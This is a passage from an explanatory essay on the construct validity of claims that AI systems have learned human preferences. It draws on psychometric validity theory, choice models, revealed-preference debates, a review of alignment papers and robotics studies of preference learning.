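# Construct validity of claims that AI systems have learned human preferences

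## Preferences, indicators and validity: the background

Machine learning papers often report that an AI system has learned human preferences or human values. In an invented but typical case, a woman reads two chatbot answers to the same question about a quarrel at work. Answer A advises raising the matter with the manager, answer B advises waiting, and she picks A. She judges several hundred such pairs. A model trained on her picks then predicts 73 of her next 100 picks correctly, and the paper reports that the model has learned what she values.

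The 73 percent is the model's agreement accuracy, the share of fresh human judgements that it predicts correctly. Nobody in the study observed what she values. Whether the number supports the claim is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a measurement as a measure of the attribute that the researcher names. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and intelligence, where a score may also fail to show what the tester takes it to show.

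When a rater picks one of two answers, her pick is a response, a click on a certain screen at a certain moment. Her preference is her ranking of the two answers, all things considered. The click may not reflect that ranking, because she may misread one of the answers or click out of boredom. She may also have no ranking and click only because the form won't let her continue otherwise. Missing rankings are not unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

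Philosophers and economists also disagree about what kind of thing a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, which makes it a state of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to the mind. On his definition, a consistent record of choices would be the preference itself rather than evidence of it. Most economists did not go that far, but philosophers still argue over whether the economists' concept is the everyday mental one or a technical one of their own.

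A value is a consideration that a person takes to matter and would endorse on reflection, such as candour or a secure job. One value can ground many preferences, and the same preference can rest on different values. The woman who picks A may prize candour, or she may simply expect to be worse off if she waits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out much of what moved them. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, mostly overlooks this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a proxy for them.

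A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or course of action. Machine learning researchers use it to represent what someone wants. The researcher chooses this mathematical representation, and nothing guarantees that anything in the person's mind has the same structure.

### What psychologists ask of a test

The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what testers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct, in their usage, is an attribute that the tester assumes people have and show in their performance. An indicator is an observable response that the tester takes as a sign of the construct. In the opening case, the clicks are indicators, and the construct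 is either a preference or a value, depending on the wording of the paper's claim.

Their worked example shows how the burden of proof depends on what the tester claims. Suppose scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, the tester needs to report only the correlation and a description of the sample. This claim concerns predictive validity, which is success in forecasting an outcome outside the data used to build the measure. But if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there is a rival explanation, which is that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail.

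In the example, further evidence supports the reading that X measures anxiety rather than ambition. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim. A theory of anxiety predicts both the presence of the first three correlations and the near absence of the last two. Similarly, agreement accuracy can be enough to support a claim that a model predicts a person's picks, but a claim that it "learned what she values" needs the kind of evidence that supports the anxiety reading.

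Collecting more human choices does not establish that a system has learned human preferences, because it is uncertain whether the choices themselves reflect those preferences. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a tester who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist had rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The psychiatrist's rating is itself a fallible indicator, and so is a click that a machine-learning paper treats as the correct answer.

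On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. The investigator has to set out enough of the network for others to accept or reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. The word "values" can cause the same problem. A researcher may use it for whatever steers a person's clicks, while a reader takes it to mean what the person would stand by after thinking it over. The two can then rightly draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

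Validity in this sense comes in degrees, and sometimes one can put rough bounds on it. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which the theory says is unrelated to creativity. Squaring the correlation gives .16, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, squaring gives .36, and the share due to creativity seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower figure tentative because the test and the laboratory problem might also share something irrelevant to creativity.

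Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the demand for varied evidence into a procedure. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement under equivalent conditions gives the same result; they describe it as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. Validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible, and when those methods are supposed to measure the same construct, their agreement is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity is evidence that the measure does not just track something else that often accompanies the construct. A test can fail because it lacks this evidence, even when all its correlations are strong.

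The social intelligence test was their classic example of failure. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike had compared its subtests with those of a mental alertness test. Three of the social subtests, which used memory, comprehension and vocabulary tasks, correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31, an average of .28. Their average correlation with mental alertness subtests of a different task type was .33. The social subtests were thus slightly more closely related to a test of something else than to one another, which gave no grounds for treating "social intelligence" as a separate trait.

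Campbell and Fiske explain many such results by arguing that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that people respond to both. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Evidently, the ratings mostly reflected the method of having classmates rate each other.

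The 73 percent in the opening case is near the reliability end of this scale. The training picks and the test picks come from one person using one pair of buttons, so the two methods are about as similar as they can be. Convergent evidence would require measuring her preference in a different way, such as asking for her reasons or seeing which advice she actually follows. Psychologists have continued to revise the theory and methods of construct validity. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues for moving from networks of laws to judging theories by how well they explain, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* rebuilds Campbell and Fiske's table with newer statistics while keeping its logic.

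### Does validity belong to the reading or to the test?

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning people attach to test scores and the actions they base on that meaning, and that it is a mistake to call a test itself valid. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions, so whether a meaning holds for other people or places remains an empirical question. The testing profession came to hold much the same position. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, reports the definition in the professions' joint standards, which requires evidence and theory to support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

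Messick used "score" for any summary of regularities in what people do, including judgements and ratings, so a reward function fitted to clicks counts as one. He named two ways an interpretation of scores can go wrong, and both can affect the same set of choices. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow. For example, several hundred questions about quarrels at work would cover little of what a person values. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores, as when a person choosing between answers favours the longer one.

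On this view, validity applies to interpretations and uses of the scores, not to the model in the opening case itself. "Predicts which answer about work she will pick" and "captures what she values" are two interpretations of the same scores, and the evidence may support the first but not the second. Anyone who publishes the second should provide convergent and discriminant evidence for it. A company that plans to let an assistant act for her based on the scores should also provide evidence about that use.

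Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In their view, validity theorists had focused too much on meaning and correlation and should have asked what exists and what causes what. Research on a test, they argue, should therefore study how the attribute produces the response rather than how it relates to other attributes.

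Their conditions for a preference claim are hard to meet. The woman must have had a preference between the two answers, and it must be true that a different preference would have led to a different click. If she had no view and clicked at random, there was nothing to measure, and no pattern of correlations can change that. If she had a view about the advice but clicked on the answer with the friendlier tone, she had a preference, but it did not produce the score.

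In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Messick also thought that directly studying how people arrive at their responses might provide the most illuminating evidence of all, and suggested having them think aloud. The camps differ mainly when such evidence is missing, because Messick will accept a strong enough argument from other sources, while Borsboom and colleagues hold that the test is valid or not regardless of what anyone has argued. Their condition also conflicts with Samuelson's definition, since a preference defined as a pattern of choices cannot cause those choices. Someone who holds that definition can still say that a model predicts choices, but should claim no more than that.

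Messick's view is probably more useful than Borsboom's for judging a paper, because it ties the amount of evidence needed to the wording of the claim. But Borsboom's question of whether there was a preference to measure is worth asking first, because if there was none, there is nothing for the rest of the inquiry to examine.

### Three routes from people to a learned preference

The opening case used comparisons. A person says which of two outputs is better, or rates each one, and researchers use these judgments to fit a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs to predict which ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the system to produce outputs that score well on such a model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions this procedure makes about the annotators, the people who compare the outputs. It assumes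 that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining their answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. These assumptions include Borsboom's two conditions.

With demonstrations, the indicator is behaviour rather than a verdict. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from what she does. A whole course of action contains more detail than a click, but it is also affected by her clumsiness and by whatever she failed to notice. The method therefore needs an assumption about how much of the behaviour reflects what she wanted.

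Sorting people into types needs much less data. The researcher draws up a short list of types in advance, such as people who want a robot to be fast and people who want it to be careful, and gives each type its own reward function. The system then assigns each person to the type that best fits her observed behaviour. The assignment may be quick and even accurate, but it is limited to the types on the list, so a person who wants the robot to be quiet will still be classified as wanting it fast or careful.

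Each of these methods needs a rule that connects rewards with behaviour, since people do not always choose what they rank highest. The usual one is the logit choice model, the assumption that the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference in their rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give its general form, under the name of Boltzmann rationality: the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility. With two options the probabilities have to add up to one, and the rule becomes what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

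P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options, and β expresses how consistently the person picks the one with the higher reward. At β = 0, she picks each option half the time. As β grows, the probability that she picks the option with the higher reward approaches 1. If A has a reward of 2, B has a reward of 1 and β is 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.368, and she picks A with probability 1/1.368, or about 73 times in 100.

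If all her pairs were like this one, a model that had her rewards exactly right would always predict that she chooses the better answer, and it would be right 73 percent of the time. If β were 3, the same model would be right 95 percent of the time. An agreement accuracy of 73 percent can therefore come from a perfect model of someone who chooses inconsistently or from a mediocre model of someone who chooses consistently.

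Fitting uses the formula in reverse to infer rewards from picks, and this can introduce construct-irrelevant variance. Suppose she picks the longer of two equally good answers 73 times in 100. With β fixed at 1, the fitted model will give the longer answer a reward about one unit higher. The formula doesn't represent her reasons for picking it. β allows only for random variation, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many human departures from the best choice are systematic, including loss aversion and the effects of how a question is framed.

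The formula also imposes a single consistent ranking on people who may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. No set of rewards can match all three preferences, because box 1 would need a higher reward than box 2, box 2 a higher reward than box 3, and box 3 a higher reward than box 1. If she compares every pair equally often and always follows her preference, each box wins as often as the others. The best-fitting rewards are then equal, so the model represents her as indifferent even though she has three firm preferences.

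### The same concepts in AI evaluation

Researchers who test language models have recently applied this vocabulary to benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) treats benchmark scores as indicators and a model's capabilities as the constructs those scores are meant to measure. Benchmarks measure the AI system, whereas preference learning measures a person and uses the model as part of the measuring instrument.

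In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2 percent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only about 41 percent of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4 percent of the articles, but this could be as little as an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the articles that two of them read, so these percentages are approximate.

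In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models alike. Those for reasoning or knowledge mostly did, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks for other abilities, the same pattern Thorndike found. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might say John either because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning.

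Desai and colleagues caution that a general level of ability may explain many of these correlations, and that a broad concept such as safety may have parts that need not correlate. They also tested for the effect that had distorted the classmates' ratings by comparing shared concept and shared scoring format as predictors of how closely two benchmarks agreed. Format had twice the weight, 0.275 against 0.138. They could make this comparison because their benchmarks used several formats, but it cannot be made in a study where every indicator is a click on one of two answers.

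## Establish what the claim says

"The model has learned human preferences" is too vague to test. A reader first has to work out whose preferences it refers to, over which options, in which situations, and how strong a link is being claimed between the model and what people want.

For the woman judging chatbot advice, the population is one person. The options are pairs of answers from one chatbot, so they leave out any advice the chatbot never gives. The situation is a session at a screen, where nothing happens to her if she picks badly. With these details filled in, the claim becomes one that anyone with the data can check: "A model trained on several hundred of one woman's picks between chatbot answers about quarrels at work predicted 73 of her next 100 picks of the same kind."

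Readers can easily overlook the options raters chose between because papers seldom print many of them. Smart and colleagues recommend examining these options, since many preference datasets contain largely nonsensical conversations in which the rater chooses the less absurd of two unrealistic answers. The rater may well prefer that answer, but her choice is weak evidence of what she would want from good ones.

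### Four levels of claim

The strength of a claim takes more care to establish, because words such as "learned", "captures" and "aligned with" do not specify it. The four levels below are a working scale for this reference, not an established one.

| Level | What the authors assert | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model predicts responses | "The model predicted 73 of her next 100 picks between answers about quarrels at work." |
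| 2 | The model captures stable preferences | "The model has learned which advice about quarrels at work she prefers, and she would rank the answers the same way next month." |
| 3 | The model captures preferences that hold in new situations and under optimisation | "The model has learned which advice she prefers, even on subjects she never judged and among answers that a chatbot has learned to write for a high score." |
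| 4 | The model captures endorsed values | "The model has learned what matters to her in advice, such as candour, and she would stand by that after thinking it over." |

Each level adds a claim that can be false even when the previous level is true. The model might predict her verdicts well this week, but she might reverse half of them next month. Her ranking of ordinary answers might be stable, but the model might misjudge the unusual answers a chatbot produces when it is trained to raise the score the model gives it. She might also consistently prefer flattering advice on every subject and wish that she didn't. A model of that preference would reach level 3 but not level 4.

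However, the levels are not strictly nested. If she clicks carelessly, a model could represent her values well and still predict her clicks badly, so the stronger claims do not always require high agreement accuracy. The wording of each level is also separate from the evidence it needs. A paper can make a level 1 claim in its results section and a level 4 claim about the same number in its conclusion, so it may need more than one verdict.

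### Whom the word "human" covers

The word "human" tells the reader which population the claim covers and doesn't affect the claim's level. A level 4 claim about one woman requires deep evidence, but only about her. A level 1 claim about people in general requires a sample of that population.

The online essay *Don’t use the phrase “human values”* lists several things the phrase can refer to, including one individual, most humans, certain humans, and humans as they would be after reflection. It recommends naming whose preferences one means. A reply, *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, defends the vagueness on the grounds that naming a target tempts everyone to argue about it. That is a fair reason to stay vague when discussing how to steer an AI system towards any goal at all, but a poor one when reporting a measurement, because the researchers have already sampled particular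 people and can say who they were.

Ouyang and colleagues specified whose preferences they meant in their 2022 paper on training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to follow instructions. They wrote, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to any broader notion of human values.

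Smart and colleagues found papers on "human" preferences in which other language models judged the paired answers, either alone or alongside people. A study that uses only a model as judge measures agreement with that model, so a claim about people needs separate evidence that the model judges as they do.

### How often papers define values

Smart and colleagues' review is the most direct evidence on how often papers leave these details out. They began with four highly cited papers, published from 2017 to 2022, that helped establish training on human preference judgements. They searched a scholarly database for papers that cite these four, collected 576 from 2016 to 2024, and sorted them by number of citations. They dropped papers that mention value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two of five co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. They added the question of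 whether a paper defines values after noticing how few did.

| Question | Result | Agreement between readers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe value? | 79% do not | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Does it treat values as preferences or as principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 87% do | 84.2% | 0.37 |
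| Does it state which humans' values it means? | 91% do not | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Is its description of values thin (abstract) or thick (set in a social context)? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Does it treat values as static or as changing? | 53% static | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Does it give the number of raters? | 29 of the 94 papers do | 63.7% | 0.06 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters when most papers get the same answer. If two readers each answered "no" for a random 80 percent of papers, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of them. The actual agreement on whether papers define value was 75.1 percent, which gives a kappa of (75.1 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.22.

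That is weak, but the main finding probably still holds. The readers disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. If the 79 percent is an average of both readers' answers, each disputed paper counts as half, and together they contribute about 12 points. Both readers therefore found no definition in about two thirds of the papers. The results for thin versus thick descriptions and for static versus changing values are much less reliable, since the readers agreed on only about half the papers.

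Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 percent, but the 15 figures they list average 70 percent. The higher figure may describe agreement after they had discussed some of their disagreements. Their figures on raters also conflict. They report that 77 percent of the papers with human raters did not state how many there were. If the 29 papers that gave a number are the other 23 percent, about 126 papers had human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

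The way the review selected papers limits its findings more than the way it read them. Papers that cite four landmark papers on preference training are more likely than others to treat values as preferences, so the 82 percent figure applies to one branch of alignment research. Sorting by citations favours older papers, and the 2024 cut-off excludes the two most recent years. The review therefore can't show that a paper from 2026 fails to define its terms, but it gives readers good reason to check for a definition rather than assume there is one.

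### Whether choices are preferences

Authors who don't define "preference" can still say they mean only a pattern of choices. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) separates three ideas called revealed preference. The first is a research programme that Samuelson began in 1938 to free economics from any reference to preferences or utility. The second is a rule that economics should use only data on choices as evidence. The third, and most disputed, is the thesis that a preference is nothing but a pattern in choices.

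The research programme produced tools for deriving utility from choices, though it did not remove utility from economics. In 1950 Houthakker showed that conditions on observable choices lead to the same predictions about demand as a theory that starts from preferences. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function, which gives each option a number, from a finite record of choices. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to forecast others. Fitting a reward model to a rater's choices works in much the same way. None of this depends on the thesis about what a preference is.

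The main objection to the thesis is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will make poor predictions about what Sam eats next. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thought its defenders had mistaken a reasonable concern that economics should be testable for a ban on mentioning states of mind.

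The same can happen with chatbot answers. Suppose the woman picks answer A because it says company rules entitle her to a meeting with the manager, but they don't. She wants advice that will work. A model fitted to her click gives a higher reward to an answer that won't work, and it will mispredict her choice once she reads the rules.

People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a man who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. He can't choose whether one does, so no record of his choices could include that decision.

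The economist Amartya Sen made a different objection, based on motives. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you ill, your concern is sympathy, because your own welfare is at stake. If you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, your concern is commitment. People who act from commitment can make themselves worse off. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) includes a 1977 passage in which Sen complained that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarize his view of what should be done and describe his actual choices.

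Whether this separates choice from preference depends on the definition of preference. Beck reports that Hausman treats a preference as an evaluation that takes in every relevant consideration, including duty. On that definition, a committed choice still expresses a preference. Sen's point then counts instead against inferring what is good for people from what they choose. A rater may choose the answer that is fairest to her colleague even though another would serve her better, and a paper would then be wrong to call the learned reward her "welfare" or "interests".

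### The defence of "preference" as a technical term

Defenders of the behavioural definition reply that these objections rely on the everyday meaning of "preference". In Beck's illustration, an economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean a state of mind, while in her models "prefers" means only "chooses when both are available". She doesn't contradict herself as long as she keeps the two meanings separate.

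The behavioural definition must still account for beliefs. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) includes them in the description of the options. Sam then chose "what seemed to be avocado cream", which implies nothing about Sam's preference for wasabi. According to Beck, Thoma proposes including every feature that would change the person's choice if they believed the option had it or lacked it. Beck objects that such a feature changes the choice because the person cares about it, so an economist must already use information about motives to pick out the relevant features. The behavioural definition was meant to avoid using that information.

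One objection to explaining choices by revealed preferences is that a pattern of choices cannot cause the choices in it. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that an explanation need not name causes, since it can instead show that many events fit a single pattern. That may be enough for economics, but not for anyone who accepts Borsboom's condition that the attribute must cause the score.

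An example from Thoma, which Beck uses against her, shows how a learned reward can fit observed choices and still be wrong. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days, but before an important meeting she drinks tea to keep calm. An observer who sees her only on ordinary days can fit a function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function fits the observed choices perfectly, but it is wrong about what makes her choose, and it will incorrectly predict that she drinks coffee before her next important meeting.

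The technical definition is a legitimate defence for a machine learning paper that uses it consistently. It fully covers level 1. Authors can also restate levels 2 and 3 as predictions of what people would choose next month or in other settings, but they then need data from next month or from those settings. The definition does not cover level 4, because whether someone endorses her own pattern of choices is a further question. Many authors do not use the definition consistently. Smart and colleagues often found "values", "preferences" and "intentions" used interchangeably, and a paper that does this no longer uses the technical meaning.

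### Whether preferences exhaust values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model that has the woman's preferences exactly right might still lack her values. They criticise four assumptions that they together call preferentism: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. The first assumption matters most for a claim about what a system has learned.

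They argue that preference is a thin concept, because it ranks one option above another without giving the reasons. Thick concepts, such as honesty, humour and health, describe a thing as well as evaluate it. The reasons for a ranking matter once the options change, because a person's ranking of old answers does not settle how she would rank new ones, or whether she would endorse the way a model extends her ranking to them.

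The best reply, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves give, is that a reward function can contain the reasons. The reward can be a weighted sum of an answer's scores on each consideration. If answer A scores 3 for candour and 1 for job security, and answer B scores 1 and 2, then weights of 1 give A a reward of 4 and B a reward of 3. A weight of 0.5 for candour and 0 for security gives rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1 under both sets of weights, so the logit choice model with β = 1 predicts in both cases that she picks A 73 percent of the time.

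If two new answers are equally candid and one scores a point higher for security, the equal weights predict that she picks the more secure answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the candour-only weights. The weights thus contain information about her reasons that her preference for A over B does not, and this kind of reward function can extend her ranking to new answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the reply falls short in two ways. First, adding up weighted scores assumes that people can always trade one value against another. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. A single number for each option can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal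 or one is higher. Second, they doubt that values are simple features of an option. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for instance, you have to work out what the person was trying to do and whether the answer helped.

The point about features is weaker, because a feature can be the output of a complicated computation. The point about trade-offs is sound, but it is an objection to using a single number more than to reward functions in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people evaluate options by separate standards, then weigh those standards against one another where they can, and then decide. They note that a reward with a separate number for each value is one way to model this.

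So the argument shows that a reward function fitted to someone's overall verdicts need not represent her values, even when it gets every verdict right. It does not rule out that a reward function could represent them. Even well-estimated weights would show only which considerations moved her, and a level 4 claim also requires that she endorse those considerations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with standards that suit their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that are negotiated by the people affected. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) agrees that preference data cannot reveal people's values where a choice is so hard that they have no preference. It predicts that such data will remain important anyway, partly because there is so much of it. It also objects that the standards for a role can conflict just as personal values can. An assistant that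 should be both candid and tactful, for example, may have to choose between two answers when neither is better by those standards.

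## Find out what a robotics study measured

Once a reader knows what a claim says, the next step is to find the number behind it and what the researchers compared to get it. Robotics researchers base the claim that a robot has learned human preferences on at least five kinds of comparison. Two of these require a user whose true preferences the researchers already know, usually a simulated one.

| Measure | What the researchers compare | What a good score shows about a real person |
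|---|---|---|
| Type classification | The type an algorithm assigns to someone and the type an expert assigns | Her behaviour looks more like one group's than another's |
| Closeness of weights | The weights a robot has learned and a simulated user's true weights | Nothing directly, since nobody knows a real person's true weights |
| Reward collected | The robot's behaviour and the best possible behaviour, both scored with the true weights | Nothing directly, for the same reason |
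| Prediction of held-out choices | A model's predictions and choices that the researchers kept out of its training | How she answers questions like those in the test |
| Users' ratings | Her ratings of the robot or of rival methods | What she thought of whatever the researchers showed her |

### Sorting workers by drilling order

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) wanted an industrial robot to adapt to the person working beside it. The person places screws at three positions on a workbench, and the robot drills them. The robot can drill each screw as soon as it is placed or wait until all the screws are in place, and workers may differ in which they prefer.

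The researchers had 18 people swap roles with the robot, so that the robot placed the screws and the people drilled them. This let the participants show how they would like the robot to do its job. Each gave three demonstrations, for a total of 54 sequences of actions.

An algorithm then sorted the sequences into groups. It described each group by a table of probabilities, such as how likely drilling is to directly follow placing a screw. It started with random tables, assigned each sequence to the table that made it most probable, and recalculated the tables. It repeated these last two steps until the assignments stopped changing. The researchers tried every number of groups from two to ten and kept the number that best balanced fit against simplicity.

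The search produced two groups. One group drilled only after every screw was in place, and the other drilled each screw right after placing it. An expert labelled the first group "safe" and the second "efficient". Because the search started at two groups, it could not have shown that one was enough.

To test the sorting, the researchers left out one participant at a time, formed the groups from the other 17, and had the algorithm classify the person left out. They compared its answers with labels an expert had assigned by hand without knowing how the algorithm worked. The two agreed 96.5 percent of the time. One wrong answer among 18 people would give 94.4 percent, so the figure is probably an average over several runs.

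The expert and the algorithm apparently both judged people by the same behaviour, the order of their actions, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. It shows that the algorithm can tell one drilling order from the other, which was not a hard task. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the high score to a clear difference between the two types. They do not give the size of each group. If 14 of the 18 people had been "efficient", a program that called everyone efficient would have agreed with the expert 78 percent of the time.

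The paper defines a person's type as her preference about what the robot does, so anyone the algorithm sorts by drilling order has a preference by definition. Participants knew from the instructions that they were showing the robot what to do, so their drilling order is better evidence of preference than behaviour researchers merely happened to observe. But someone might drill each screw immediately because it is the nearest task, or wait because the robot's arm is in the way. The study also did not measure the motive implied by the label "safe".

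Swapping roles also may not show what a person wants the robot to do, since a woman who is happy to drill next to a robot's arm may not want the robot to drill next to her fingers. The researchers assumed that people wanted the same drilling order in both situations, and report that answers to a questionnaire after the experiment confirmed this. They don't give the questionnaire's wording or the answers, although it is the paper's only direct evidence of what participants wanted from the robot. User ratings appeared only in a version for a 2015 conference.

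The remaining results concern the robot's performance. For each type, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the demonstrations. They then simulated the task 100 times for each participant, replacing more and more of the person's actions with random ones. The robot collected about as much reward as one whose reward function an expert had written by hand, and it was more robust to the random actions than an earlier method. This is useful evidence of robustness, but the score came from a reward function, not from the participants.

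In a second task, six people refinished two sides of a box that the robot held for them. The algorithm again found two groups, those who started on the left and those who started on the right. Here "preference" means little more than which side someone refinishes first. That may be all the information the robot needs to turn the box the right way.

The 96.5 percent figure supports the claim "The algorithm sorts workers by drilling order much as an expert does." That is weaker than even a level 1 claim, because it describes demonstrations people have already given and does not predict what they will do next.

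### Simulated users and their true weights

Researchers who compare learning algorithms often replace the person with a simulated user, a program whose reward function they wrote. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a path and its distance from people. Because the researchers know the true weights, they can check how close the algorithm came to them. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviewed the two main ways of measuring this and found that either can mislead.

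The first way is to compare the learned weights with the true ones. A common measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The second is to let the robot plan with the learned weights and then score its behaviour with the true ones. Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the robot's score.

In the study's example, a robot drives to a goal along smooth curves, and the user wants a short path and a smooth ride. The true weights on length and smoothness are [.5, .5]. Estimate A, [.4, .6], puts too much weight on smoothness, and estimate B, [.6, .4], puts too much on length. The alignment for A is (.5 × .4 + .5 × .6) divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, .707 and .721, which gives .98. By symmetry, B's alignment is also .98. The rewards are negative because length and jerkiness both subtract from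 them.

| Weights | Alignment | Reward, first goal | Regret, first goal | Reward, second goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True [.5, .5] | 1 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| A [.4, .6] | .98 | −5.92 | .08 | −3.56 | .17 |
| B [.6, .4] | .98 | −6.36 | .52 | −3.39 | 0 |

The two estimates score equally well on alignment, but B's regret is more than six times A's on the way to the first goal. When the goal moves, the order reverses and B does as well as the true weights. (The paper prints B's share of the best possible reward for the second goal as .1, but with a regret of 0 it must be 1.) A researcher who tested only one goal would have chosen A if it was the first and B if it was the second.

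This happens because the weights affect a robot's behavior only through the path it plans. A small change in the weights often leaves the best path the same, but at some point a slightly larger change makes the robot go around the other side of an obstacle, and the reward jumps. The weights at which these jumps occur depend on the room's layout.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, the robot can lose any amount of reward unless the alignment is exactly 1. Similarly, a robot that collects nearly all the possible reward in its training task may collect almost none in some test task.

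Worst cases may be rare, so they also ran simulations of three tasks: driving among people, driving on a road with another car, and serving drinks with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 sets of weights at random, randomly chose some as the true weights of simulated users, and treated all 100 as estimates of those true weights. They repeated this with 40 different random draws. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship between two measures.

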